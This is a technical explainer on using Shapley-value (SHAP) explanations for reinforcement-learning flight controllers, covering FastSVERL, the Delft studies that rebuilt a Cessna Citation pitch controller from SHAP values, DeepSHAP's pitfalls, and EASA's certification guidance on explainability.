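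### Learning the scores

Exact calculation requires an average over the agent's states for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, and outcome scores also require the return that follows. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate these quantities, a method they call FastSVERL:

1. The first network learns the behaviour function. It receives a state with some inputs masked and tries to reproduce the policy's action probabilities. Many states look identical once masked, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the quantity required.
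2. For outcome scores, a second network learns the return when the agent acts on partial information in one chosen state. It takes that state and the coalition as additional inputs, so that a single network covers every combination.
3. The last network takes a state and outputs all of its Shapley values. Training fits them with the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, and a final correction makes them add up.

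They tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code from clues. The smallest version has eight inputs and 53 states, so exact scores were available for comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each of the three networks, which allows a typical error of almost 0.1. An error of that size would matter for a behaviour score of 0.25. Errors also accumulated because each network learned from the previous one's estimates.

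The larger versions of the game have too many states for an exact check:

| Inputs | States (at least) | Training updates, outcome scores | Final loss, outcome scores | Final loss, behaviour scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 679,000 | 0.16 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 570,000 | 0.63 | 0.0010 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 556,000 | 0.76 | 0.0019 |

The number of updates hardly depends on the size of the game, but the loss measures how well the last network fits the earlier network's estimates, which could be wrong. The loss for outcome scores rose almost fivefold from the smallest of these games to the largest, though part of the rise may reflect the wider range of returns in games with more guesses. Beechey and Şimşek compared outcome scores with exact values only in the 53-state game and a seven-state grid. They have no convergence proof for the network that learns the returns,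 and they did not record how much computing the experiments used.

They also tested whether explanations stay accurate while an agent is still learning, as the Citation controller does in flight. When the policy changed quickly, the error in the prediction scores rose sharply with one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. If this result from a 53-state game also applies to flight, an aircraft that updates its policy 50 times a second would need perhaps 500 explanation updates a second.

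### From board games to a pitch controller

None of this work has been applied to anything like flight control. The 2025 framework defines behaviour scores for continuous commands but gives no example, and the FastSVERL experiments use only discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect that extending the method to continuous actions will be straightforward. They see continuous states as the harder problem, because the method needs to know how often the agent visits each part of the state space, and recorded experience covers a continuous space only sparsely.

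An engineer with a simulator could avoid most of the approximation for a controller with four inputs. Four inputs form only 16 coalitions, so explaining one state takes 16 simulated flights, or 1,600 if the engineer simulates each coalition with 100 samples of turbulence. The engineer would still have to estimate the average command for each coalition.

The definition of outcome scores is a bigger obstacle, because information is withheld from the agent only in the state being explained. A board game can return to the same state, but an aircraft almost never returns to exactly the same pitch rate, angle of attack and pitch angle. The altered command would therefore last for a single 20-millisecond step before the full policy took over and corrected its effect. Most scores would be tiny and would reveal little about an oscillation that builds up over several seconds.

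Withholding an input for a second, or for the whole flight as in the global version, would have a larger effect. But the aircraft would then drift into states that the full policy never visits, where averages from normal flights no longer apply. The longer the engineer withholds the input, the less the substitute commands resemble what the full policy would do.

### Delay, saturation, memory and rare events

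A delay can destabilise a loop even when the policy stays the same. With the command $u = -1.05x$, the aircraft in the opening example removes 95 per cent of its error at every step. If each command takes effect one step late, the error oscillates instead and grows by about 2.5 per cent per step. The SHAP values are the same in both cases. Outcome scores would reflect the delay only if the simulator includes it. With the delay, $x$ no longer describes the whole state, because the next error also depends on a command that has been sent but has not yet taken effect. Beechey and Şimşek say that their methods also apply when the agent sees only part of the state, but in their test games the state is exactly what the agent sees.

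Actuator limits cause a different problem, because SHAP explains the policy's command, not the actuator's movement. Suppose the actuator in the same example can deliver at most 1 unit in either direction. At an error of 12, the policy $-0.2x$, which was stable without this limit, commands −2.4. The actuator delivers −1, and the error rises to 12.2. Once the error exceeds 10, no command can reduce it. SHAP would still attribute a strong correction to $x$, and the outcome score would still be positive, because −1 leaves a smaller error than no action would.

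Some policies also have a memory, such as a running total of past errors. If an analyst hides the current pitch rate from such a policy, its memory still holds a nearly identical reading from 20 milliseconds earlier, so the current reading may appear unimportant. Treating the memory as another input gives it a score but doesn't show which past measurements contributed to it. Mastermind avoids this problem because all earlier guesses and clues stay on the board as separate inputs, so each can get its own score. Listing one second of history for the four pitch inputs in the same way would take 200 inputs.

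Averaging explanations over many states can hide rare sequences of events. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction scores average to zero for every input over the states the agent visits, because the positive and negative deviations cancel. Analysts can average the absolute values instead, but that still weights each state by how often it occurs. A ten-second oscillation that happens once in 100 hours takes up 500 of 18 million control steps. If an input's average absolute score is 0.5 degrees in normal flight and 10 degrees during the oscillation, the oscillation raises the overall average by about 0.0003 degrees. FastSVERL has a related weakness. It trains on states in proportion to how often the agent visits them, so a large error in a rare state hardly affects the loss. An engineer looking for dangerous sequences should first select them from simulated failures or near-misses,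 then explain those states separately.

### A fault that only outcome scores reveal

The case for outcome scores would be much stronger if they revealed a known closed-loop fault that ordinary SHAP does not. Researchers could adapt the planted-fault test suggested for ordinary SHAP by building pairs of pitch controllers, one sound and one faulty, whose SHAP plots an engineer cannot tell apart. In one pair, the faulty controller could respond slightly too strongly to pitch rate, given the delay in the elevator, so that the aircraft oscillates after a gust. Engineers would then try to identify the faulty controller using either ordinary SHAP values or outcome scores.

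A third group should receive only recordings of the simulated flights. Anyone who can calculate outcome scores can already simulate the closed loop, and a plot of pitch angle against time would show the oscillation. The scores would therefore be worth the extra work only if they helped engineers find the cause. The engineers in each group could name the input whose gain needs to change, and the researchers could change that gain and repeat the simulated flights. If the engineers with outcome scores stopped the oscillation more often than those with recordings, and did not blame more inputs in the sound controllers, the scores would be worth using for debugging.

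## A flight-control test: controllers rebuilt from SHAP values

If SHAP values reveal a control law, an engineer should be able to build a controller from them and get the same commands. Two studies at Delft tried this with Heyer and colleagues' learned controller for the Cessna Citation. Van Zijl's 2022 master's thesis, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, examined ordinary flight. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen then tested the same kind of controller close to a stall and in a sideslip with the nose pointing 13 degrees away from the direction of travel. Both studies used simulations with perfect sensors.

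### Explaining a network that keeps changing

Because the controller keeps learning in flight, van Zijl looked for periods in which its weights hardly changed. His method, constant weight segment detection, works on a recording of the weights:

1. Store the weights at the start of the flight.
2. Move forward until any weight differs from its stored value by more than 5 per cent of the spread between the largest and smallest weights. Mark a border there and store the new weights.
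3. Repeat to the end of the flight, then keep only the segments that last at least 200 time steps, or four seconds.
4. In each segment, freeze the network with the weights from the midpoint and compute SHAP values for the frozen network.

Van Zijl used DeepSHAP with 200 background states. On a simulated 270-second flight with climbs, descents and turns, the method found eight segments for the pitch controller, covering 77 per cent of the flight, and 16 for the roll and yaw controller, covering 68 per cent. The uncovered parts include the periods when the weights changed fastest, which an engineer would most want explained. The method also needs the complete record of weights, so he could run it only after the flight.

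In every segment, each input's SHAP value plotted against the input formed a straight line. This allows a simple reconstruction. If input $x_i$ has the SHAP value $c_i x_i + d_i$, adding up the values and the base value $\phi_0$ gives

$$u = \Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_i d_i\Bigr) + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

The network has no constant terms, so it outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. Van Zijl concluded that the bracket must be zero too, which leaves only the slopes $c_i$. They work like the gains of a conventional controller. Averaged over all the segments, his elevator law is

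$$u = -0.408\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta + 0.746\,(q - q_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $q$ is the pitch rate, $q_{\text{ref}}$ its reference, $\alpha$ the angle of attack and $\theta$ the pitch angle. The output $u$ is the change in elevator angle from trim, the setting that holds steady flight. Positive values of $u$ push the nose down.

To check the result, van Zijl compared the real elevator command with three others: the frozen network's command, the sum of the SHAP values, and the straight-line formula fitted to each segment. These three coincided. SHAP values always add up to the network's output, so their match with the frozen network was guaranteed, but the formula's match shows that the frozen network was almost linear across the states it encountered. The real command differed from all three because the weights had been frozen, and some difference remained even when he cut the flight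 into segments of 20 time steps.

### Flying the formula

Van Zijl also used the averaged formulas to control the simulated aircraft on the same flight profile, with no further learning. The aircraft stayed stable. It followed the roll-rate reference closely and kept the sideslip within 0.2 degrees, but its pitch rate was clearly offset from the reference. He suspects that the pitch controller needs to adapt to changes in airspeed. Another possible cause is that a fixed formula has no way to remove a persistent error. A learning controller keeps changing its weights while an error lasts, much as the integral term in a conventional controller keeps adding to the command.

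This flight is the best evidence in either study that SHAP can yield a usable control law, since small errors in the commands had 270 seconds to build up. It is weaker evidence that the slopes match the network's, because a business jet is naturally stable and many other sets of gains would probably have worked for the same gentle profile.

Van Zijl's most practical result comes from a simulated fault in which he cut the ailerons' effectiveness to a quarter at 67 seconds. About 50 seconds later, the aircraft was following its roll-rate reference again, and the SHAP slopes for the aileron had become much steeper, as they should. The slopes for the rudder had also steepened, although nothing was wrong with the rudder, and the sideslip now peaked at about 0.5 degrees instead of 0.1. Van Zijl attributes this to the neurons that the two outputs share. He suggests giving each output its own network,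 but whether that would fix the problem remains to be tested. The SHAP slopes gave a useful lead for debugging, because a recording of the flight would have shown the sideslip but not that the network had changed its rudder response to roll rate.

### Near stall and in a sideslip

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen wanted to know whether the straight lines came from the controller or from the gentle flying conditions. Their simulated aircraft stalls at an angle of attack of 10 to 11 degrees, which corresponds to about 55 metres per second at their chosen altitude. They trained the controller on three manoeuvres to follow a reference that swung up and down by 5 degrees per second.

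| Manoeuvre | Flight condition | Weight variation in the segment | Rebuilt controller's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate, 0.2 Hz | 58 m/s, near stall | 7.8% | Right shape, mostly the wrong level |
| Pitch rate, 0.05 Hz | 56 m/s, near stall | 7.2% | Missed a second frequency |
| Roll rate, 0.2 Hz | 90 m/s, 13° of sideslip | 1.9% | Close for both aileron and rudder |

Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds, compared with about 60 in ordinary flight, and roughly half of the attempts at the slow pitch manoeuvre failed. During the fast manoeuvre, the aircraft stalled several times and recovered, but a simple conventional controller recovered about as well, so de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attribute the recovery to the aircraft's natural stability. The learned controller diverged in the last 25 seconds of that run, and they left those seconds out of the analysis.

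For each manoeuvre, they chose one segment in which no weight varied by more than 10 per cent of the largest weight, a limit they call rather arbitrary. They froze the network with the weights from the segment's midpoint and ran DeepSHAP on it with 200 random background states. The plots again showed straight lines, even near the stall. They fitted a line to each plot, dropped the constant as van Zijl had done, and computed what the resulting controller would have commanded in the recorded states.

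The lateral controller passed this check, but both pitch controllers failed. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen first say that SHAP seems unable to predict the control law properly in these cases, then attribute the failure to the assumption of constant weights. To test this, they split the fast pitch segment into ten pieces and one cycle of the slow manoeuvre into six, with new weights and SHAP values for each piece. The rebuilt controllers then followed the real commands better. In the slow manoeuvre, they reproduced more of the second frequency, but overall accuracy suffered. All these matches were judged from plots, and the study gives no error figures.

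The slopes differed from segment to segment, most for the pitch angle and, in the fast manoeuvre, the angle of attack. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen conclude that the controller uses a simple linear law and continually changes its gains, like an extreme form of gain scheduling. The network became slightly nonlinear only during the stalls and recoveries. In their view, SHAP succeeded because it revealed this strategy once they used shorter segments.

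### Changing gains or a curved law

The second frequency in the elevator command cannot come from a linear law with fixed gains, because such a law only rescales and adds the oscillations in its inputs. It could come from changing gains. If an input and its gain both oscillate at 0.05 Hz, their product contains an oscillation at 0.1 Hz, since

$$\sin^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t)$$

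But a fixed law that squares its input would produce exactly the same oscillation, so the frequency alone does not settle the matter.

Several other findings suggest that the gains were changing. Some weights did oscillate during the slow manoeuvre, and Van Zijl's comparison with a frozen network showed directly that weight changes caused the mismatch in ordinary flight. The improvement from shorter pieces is also stronger evidence than it may seem. Splitting the data would help with a fixed curved law if each piece had its own constant, but these rebuilt controllers have none. For example, if a policy outputs $\tanh(x)$ and the inputs are near 1, the output is about 0.76 and the slope is 0.42. A line with that slope and no constant gives only 0.42, and shortening the piece doesn't remove the error.

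That example also shows a weakness in the reconstruction. Dropping the constant is safe if the network is linear down to zero inputs, but near the stall the angle of attack was between about 4 and 12 degrees. A network can be almost linear over that range and still curve between there and zero. A missing constant would produce commands with the right shape at the wrong level, which is what happened in the fast manoeuvre. SHAP already supplies the constant, as $\phi_0 + \sum_i d_i$, so the reconstruction could have kept it without extra computation.

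De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plot the real command and the rebuilt controller's command, but not the frozen network's. Adding the frozen network's command would separate the explanations. If it missed the real command by as much as the rebuilt controller did, the changing weights would be the cause. If it matched the real command, the cause would be the SHAP values or the straight-line fit. Computing this curve for a 200-second segment takes 10,000 runs of a very small network.

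Even if the gains do change, the term "gain scheduling" fits only loosely. With a conventional schedule, an aircraft that returns to the same speed and altitude gets the same gains back. Here the gains depend on the controller's weights, which depend on everything the controller has experienced. Van Zijl noticed that the gain on the angle of attack seemed to follow the airspeed, but the gain changed first, which counts against airspeed as the cause. Engineers can review a conventional schedule before takeoff, but in these studies the gains were available only after the flight. The control law that engineers have flown on a real Citation II also updates its own gains, so it presents the same difficulty.

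De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen also conclude that linear laws are generally "more optimal" for this controller. SHAP cannot show that, and they did not compare the controller with a nonlinear one. A simpler possible explanation is that the network was nearly linear before training and stayed that way because adjusting its gains reduced the error well enough. Its initial weights are close to zero, which keeps the inputs to the hyperbolic tangent small, and for small inputs the function is almost a straight line (at 0.3 it differs from the line by only 3 per cent).

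### The same law with opposite signs

Van Zijl found a negative slope for the pitch rate. He called this destabilising in theory, and explained that the controller was overcoming the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found a positive slope and described it as stabilising. Much of this contradiction may come from the choice of inputs. Van Zijl's network receives the pitch rate and its error, while the later plots show the pitch rate and its reference. Rewritten in terms of the reference, van Zijl's law becomes

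$$u = 0.338\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta - 0.746\,q_{\text{ref}}$$

The law is the same, but the pitch rate now has a positive slope. Suppose the pitch rate and its reference are both 5 degrees per second, and both average zero in the background data. In the first form, the pitch rate has a SHAP value of −2.04 degrees and the error has a value of 0. In the second, the pitch rate has a value of 1.69 degrees and the reference −3.73 degrees. An engineer who judges controllers by the sign of the pitch rate's SHAP value would therefore make opposite decisions about the same controller, depending on which form was used.

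The slopes for the angle of attack and pitch angle also have opposite signs in the two studies, and the choice between error and reference does not explain the difference. The slopes may really have changed sign near the stall. However, van Zijl attributed one sign to the controller counteracting the aircraft's natural stability, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attributed the other to the controller reducing a dangerously high angle of attack. Since either sign could be plausibly explained, a plausible explanation did little to confirm that the slopes were right.

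### A constant input always scores zero

Two further problems concern the later study's plots, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen discuss neither. Both depend on whether the network received the tracking error or the reference itself. The text lists the tracking error among the inputs, but the plots and formulas use the reference. The plotted values fit the reference better, since they run from −5 to 5 degrees per second in the pitch manoeuvres and stay at 13 degrees in the sideslip. The following points assume that the network received the reference.

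The reference sideslip had a SHAP value of exactly zero for both aileron and rudder, and De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen infer that the controller holds the sideslip without relying on the reference. The zero doesn't support that inference, because the reference was 13 degrees throughout the segment and the background data came from the same segment. As He and colleagues explain, DeepSHAP includes an input by replacing its background value with its actual value, and here both values were 13. The score would be zero even if changing the reference to 12 degrees made the network move the rudder by 10 degrees.

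The rebuilt controller gives better evidence on this point, because it matched the real rudder command closely without a term for the reference sideslip. A gain of 0.05 degrees of rudder per degree of reference would have added 0.65 degrees to every command, which would be obvious on a plot covering about one degree. The conclusion may therefore be roughly right for this segment, although the zero score does not support it. A direct test would be to change the reference by one degree and record how far the rudder command moves.

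The measured sideslip has a milder form of the same problem, because it varied only between 12.98 and 13.02 degrees. Its SHAP values for the rudder span roughly 0.0004 degrees, judging from the plots' axes, while those for the roll rate span roughly 0.06 degrees. Dividing each span by the range of its input gives about 0.01 degrees of rudder per degree of sideslip and 0.006 degrees of rudder per degree per second of roll rate. The sideslip seems negligible in the plot mainly because the controller held it so steady.

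### Scores larger than the elevator's range

In the fast pitch manoeuvre, the SHAP value axes extend to about ±20 degrees for the pitch rate and ±40 degrees for its reference, although the elevator can move only from −20.05 to 14.90 degrees. The two SHAP values have opposite signs and largely cancel because the pitch rate stays close to its reference. Taken alone, each value describes an off-manifold state, such as a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second with a reference of −5.

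DeepSHAP can make such scores larger than they should be. Take a policy whose command in degrees is

$$u = 20\tanh\bigl(0.4\,(q - q_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Let the pitch rate be 5, the reference 4.5, and both background values zero. The command is about 4 degrees.

| Method | Pitch rate | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 39.5 | −35.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 21.1 | −17.1 |

Both pairs add up to the command. But if the network received a pitch rate of 5 and a reference of zero, it would command 19.3 degrees, not 39.5, because the hyperbolic tangent levels off. DeepSHAP doesn't account for this because it never runs the network on that combination of inputs. The pitch rate and its reference nearly cancel in both the actual and the background state, so DeepSHAP applies the steep slope near zero to each input separately.

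As a result, DeepSHAP plots can stay straight far beyond the point where the network's response flattens. The straight lines in the Delft plots are good evidence that the network is nearly linear while the pitch rate follows its reference, but poor evidence of what happens when the pitch rate departs from it, for instance after a gyroscope fails. Exact Shapley values would show the flattening, and they take little computation for four inputs.

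### Reading the gains from the network

An engineer who wants the gains of such a small network can calculate them without SHAP. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, $v_j$ the weight from that neuron to the output, $h_j$ the neuron's activity, and $L$ the scale of the output. The gain on input $i$ is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i} = L\Bigl(1 - \tanh^2 \sum_k v_k h_k\Bigr)\sum_j v_j\,(1 - h_j^2)\,w_{ji}$$

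This calculation needs no background data, and the weights don't have to stay constant for any period, so the flight computer could record the gains at every time step. If the network stays close to linear, both brackets are close to 1 and the gain is $L\sum_j v_j w_{ji}$. Computing the gains on all four inputs then takes about 40 multiplications.

*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) used derivatives in this way for a learned controller that flew on a real unmanned aircraft. The researchers compared the slope of the network's response to each input at level flight with the gains of a conventional autopilot. The values were similar, which the researchers say increases trust in the controller. They also plotted the response to each input over a wider range and found that, for some inputs, a slope averaged over a larger region would describe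 the network better than the slope at a single point.

This main weakness of derivatives could be a reason to prefer SHAP, which compares states further apart. But DeepSHAP loses part of this advantage on the Citation controller, as the hyperbolic tangent example shows. The response curves provide the same information without mixing the effects of several inputs. Neither Delft study reports comparing SHAP slopes with derivatives, so neither shows that SHAP revealed anything the simpler calculation would have missed.

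### Flying the rebuilt controller near stall

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen write that they could have repeated the simulations with the rebuilt controllers flying the aircraft, but preferred to compare commands in the same recorded states as a more direct contrast. That comparison can miss a dangerous flaw in a rebuilt controller. In the earlier example, the error grows by 10 per cent per step without a command, and the original policy $-0.2x$ shrinks it by 10 per cent per step. On a recording of the original policy that starts with an error of 1, the commands of a rebuilt policy $-0.09x$ would differ from the original's by at most 0.11, and by less than 0.001 after 45 steps, because the original policy has already removed almost all of the error. If the rebuilt policy flew the aircraft itself, the error would grow by 1 per cent per step and double about every 70 steps.

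A full test would fly five controllers from the same starting points near the stall, with the same gusts:

- the original, which keeps learning;
- the same network with its weights frozen;
- a linear controller with gains from SHAP, including the constant;
- a linear controller with gains from the derivatives;
- a linear controller with SHAP gains that change over time, as recorded in the original flight.

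The researchers would set limits beforehand on the pitch-rate error and the peak angle of attack. They would also compare all the controllers' commands in the recorded states and in states with one falsified sensor reading. If the frozen network flew as well as the original, continual adaptation would not explain the original controller's success. If the frozen network flew worse and the controller with changing gains did not, that would strongly support de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's reading. However, the controller with changing gains would replay gains from another flight, so a gust at a different moment could make it fly worse for reasons unrelated to SHAP. If the derivatives worked as well as the SHAP gains, there would be little reason to use SHAP on this network.

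SHAP is more useful for larger networks. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a single controller for the elevator, ailerons and rudder. According to van Zijl, its attitude network has 5,056 weights. The controller is trained before the flight, so its weights can stay fixed while an engineer explains it. De Haro Pizarroso applied SHAP to a controller of this type in a longer thesis on the same subject. The preliminary results in the shorter paper indicate much more complex, nonlinear control laws, so straight lines would not be enough to rebuild such a controller.

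*ReShap* (2026) has since used Shapley values to rebuild other policies as decision trees and linear rules, for Atari games and a simulated lunar lander with eight physical inputs. The rebuilt lander policy only has to pick the right one of four engine commands. A rebuilt elevator controller must also get the size of each command right, fifty times a second, and the aircraft responds to every error.

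## What aviation authorities require an explanation to show

The Delft studies used SHAP to find out how a learned controller works. An aviation authority has to decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to carry people, and it relies mainly on evidence of how the manufacturer specified, built and checked each system. Its rules assume that a person designed the software. Authorities and engineers are now working out what should replace the evidence that manufacturers can't produce for a neural network, and explanations are one candidate.

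### How authorities approve conventional flight software

Approval starts with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each aircraft function can fail and classify them by their worst effect. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For large aircraft, European and American rules require such failures to be extremely improbable, which authorities interpret as an average of less than one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. Authorities also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

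Engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware because parts wear out and manufacturers record how often. Software doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it has the same effect whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Authorities therefore use a development assurance level (DAL) for software instead of a failure rate. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that doesn't affect safety, and they determine how much evidence the developer has to produce.

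For airborne software, that evidence usually follows DO-178C, a standard developed by the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Its central idea is traceability from requirements to code. For a conventional pitch controller, a system requirement might be to damp unwanted pitching. From this, the developer derives a software requirement that the elevator command include the pitch rate multiplied by a gain, which is looked up by airspeed in a table. A more detailed requirement specifies how to interpolate between table entries, and a few lines of code implement it.

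Reviewers trace this chain down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that serves no requirement and might do something unintended in flight. The developer also writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

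### Why testing alone is not enough

A developer might hope to replace all this with a very long test. If failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, the test must be so long that a controller exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without failing:

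$$e^{-10^{-9}\,T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 10^9 \ln 20 \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
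|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 30 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 300,000 |

A million simulations running at once in real time would cover 3 billion hours in about four months, but they would measure the failure rate in the simulator, with its gusts, sensor faults and stall behaviour. If the simulated aircraft recovers from a stall more easily than the real one, running more hours won't correct the error. Long simulations are useful evidence, but they can't establish a failure rate of one per billion hours without equally strong evidence that the simulator is accurate.

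### The step that a neural network breaks

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, have run a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to a technical meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contrasts conventional and machine-learning development. People design conventional software for other people to understand, and can trace its source code to functional requirements. They can't directly understand a machine-learning model's complex design or trace its low-level details to the functions that the aircraft needs.

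A reviewer can trace each operation in the code for the Citation's pitch controller (multiplication, addition and the hyperbolic tangent) to a requirement. The network's 50 weights can't be traced this way, because no requirement specifies, for example, what the weight from the angle of attack to the seventh hidden neuron should be. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. The network's calculation has no branches, so one test runs every statement in it but shows only the command for one state.

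SHAP doesn't provide the missing link between the controller's weights and its requirements, because it scores inputs. An engineer can compare the pitch rate's SHAP score with a requirement to damp pitching, but that checks only one command and doesn't show why any particular weight is there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to replace the missing link with *learning assurance*. Developers would take planned steps to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, copes with new data and is robust. They would also have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is to work, and show that their training and test data represent it. The safety argument would then depend much more on data and on performance within that domain than on the meaning of each line of code.

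### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA also wants explanations. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It divides explainability into two kinds according to who needs the information.

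*Development and post-operational explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need a detailed view of the model. EASA expects it to help them establish causal relationships between the model's inputs and output, find the model's limits, and locate errors or poor performance in parts of the input space. *Operational explainability* should help end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and build trust in it.

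A SHAP plot of an elevator command is the kind of explanation meant for engineers. EASA's definition doesn't specify how to fill in missing inputs, although marginal SHAP suits causal questions about the model better than conditional SHAP does. Accident investigators would also need to interpret SHAP scores carefully, because in the two-sensor example the working sensor had the highest score after the other failed.

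An onboard computer could easily calculate exact SHAP values for a four-input network 50 times a second, but no pilot could use the resulting 200 scores a second. A pilot needs to know that the controller is near the edge of its approved conditions or about to disconnect, which SHAP scores don't show.

Pilots' representatives want more transparency than this. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading would exclude most deep networks, even those with SHAP values, because a breakdown by input doesn't explain the processing.

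### What EASA's objectives ask for

The objectives that deal most directly with explaining a model to engineers and authorities are short:

- EXP-01: identify everyone other than end users who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise.
- EXP-02: describe what each of them needs in order to support development and learning assurance.
- EXP-03: identify and document the methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for individual outputs, or for both.
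- EXP-04: design the system so that it can indicate the level of confidence in its output.

For EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals. One is to strengthen the link between input and output, which attribution addresses directly. Another is to detect remaining bias, and SHAP can suggest possible biases for an engineer to test. The third, the absence of unintended behaviours, is much harder to establish because it covers every state the aircraft may meet. EASA asks only that explanations support this goal, so an applicant could combine them with tests or formal verification.

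EXP-03 distinguishes explanations of individual outputs from explanations of the whole model, and EASA insists that applicants state which they mean. The SHAP values for one elevator command explain an individual output, but the elevator law that van Zijl averaged over many segments of a flight is a claim about the whole controller. That claim needs evidence from the whole operational design domain, which one simulated flight profile does not provide.

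EASA refers applicants to *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, for suitable explanation methods. The report's detailed example is a system that detects other aircraft visually. From this report, EASA lists local approximation, visualisation of a network's internal activity, and saliency maps as ways to explain individual outputs. The list doesn't name SHAP, but "local approximation" could include it, since SHAP fits a simple additive formula around one state. EASA calls the material illustrative and says it applies particularly to networks that process images, so an applicant can't cite it as approval of SHAP for flight control.

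EXP-03 and the guidance beneath it also do not require a test of whether an explanation is faithful. An applicant could document DeepSHAP as the chosen method, and the objective would not require comparing its results with exact Shapley values or with the network's response to a faulty sensor. The word "reliable" in EASA's definition implies that some such check is needed, but an applicant and an authority could disagree about which one.

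By contrast, another part of Issue 2 sets specific objectives for surrogate models, the fast models that engineers often train to stand in for slow physical simulations. The applicant should record the accuracy and fidelity of the original model, so that the surrogate's accuracy can be checked, and should identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. An explanation also stands in for something more complex, and an engineer can rely on it just as heavily. EASA could ask for the same evidence about explanations without needing a new principle.

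SHAP doesn't help with EXP-04, because it divides a command among the inputs, and the shares add up whether or not the command is right. Confidence is also harder to define for a controller than for an image classifier. An image either contains an aircraft or doesn't, but several elevator commands may be acceptable in the same state, and how good each one is depends on the commands that follow.

EASA's guidance on reusing a trained model fits what is known about SHAP fairly well. If a developer puts the model into a new installation with different operating conditions, the applicant should apply EXP-03 again. If only the computing platform changes, EASA expects no change to that objective. In a new aircraft, the SHAP values may differ even if the network's weights are the same, because the background data should come from the new flight conditions.

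EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it says is impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It accepts that a complex network may still not be transparent enough after learning assurance, and that applicants may not always be able to examine its inner workings closely enough to meet every objective. In that case they may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as run-time assurance.

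### A learned pitch controller under Issue 2

None of these objectives gives a route to approval for the Citation's learned controller, because Issue 2 leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. Issue 2 deals mainly with supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, and has some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, and the data change as the policy does. Reviewers would have to judge the simulator, the reward and how training explored the flight envelope, as well as any recorded data.

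EASA also restricts machine-learning components by criticality. For supervised learning, it will initially accept them only if none of their items is at level A or B, the two most critical levels. A network with sole control of the elevator would very probably be at level A. In conventional designs, an independent second system can sometimes justify a lower level for one of the two, but EASA will not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component until it has more experience with the technology.

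Whether Issue 2 applies also depends on the pilot's role. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people who carry out every action themselves, and Level 2 systems, which may act automatically while a person retains full oversight and can override them at any time. A learned controller is plausibly Level 2 if the pilot can disconnect it and control the elevator through a separate path. If every command has to pass through the network, the pilot can't override it, and the system looks more like Level 3, advanced automation, which Issue 2 doesn't cover.

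### From guidance to binding rules

EASA says that Issue 2 of its Concept Paper is not definitive guidance, and publishing it didn't oblige anyone to follow it. But EASA can make guidance binding on a particular project through a special condition, which it can impose when existing specifications don't cover a new feature. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) sets out one such condition, issued after a developer proposed to embed a neural network in a system. It cites the specifications for small aeroplanes, which EASA found inadequate on AI explainability. Applicants under this condition must show compliance with each applicable objective in Issue 1 of the Concept Paper, so some applicants already have to address explainability. Issue 1 covers only Level 1 systems, however, which excludes a controller that moves the elevator itself.

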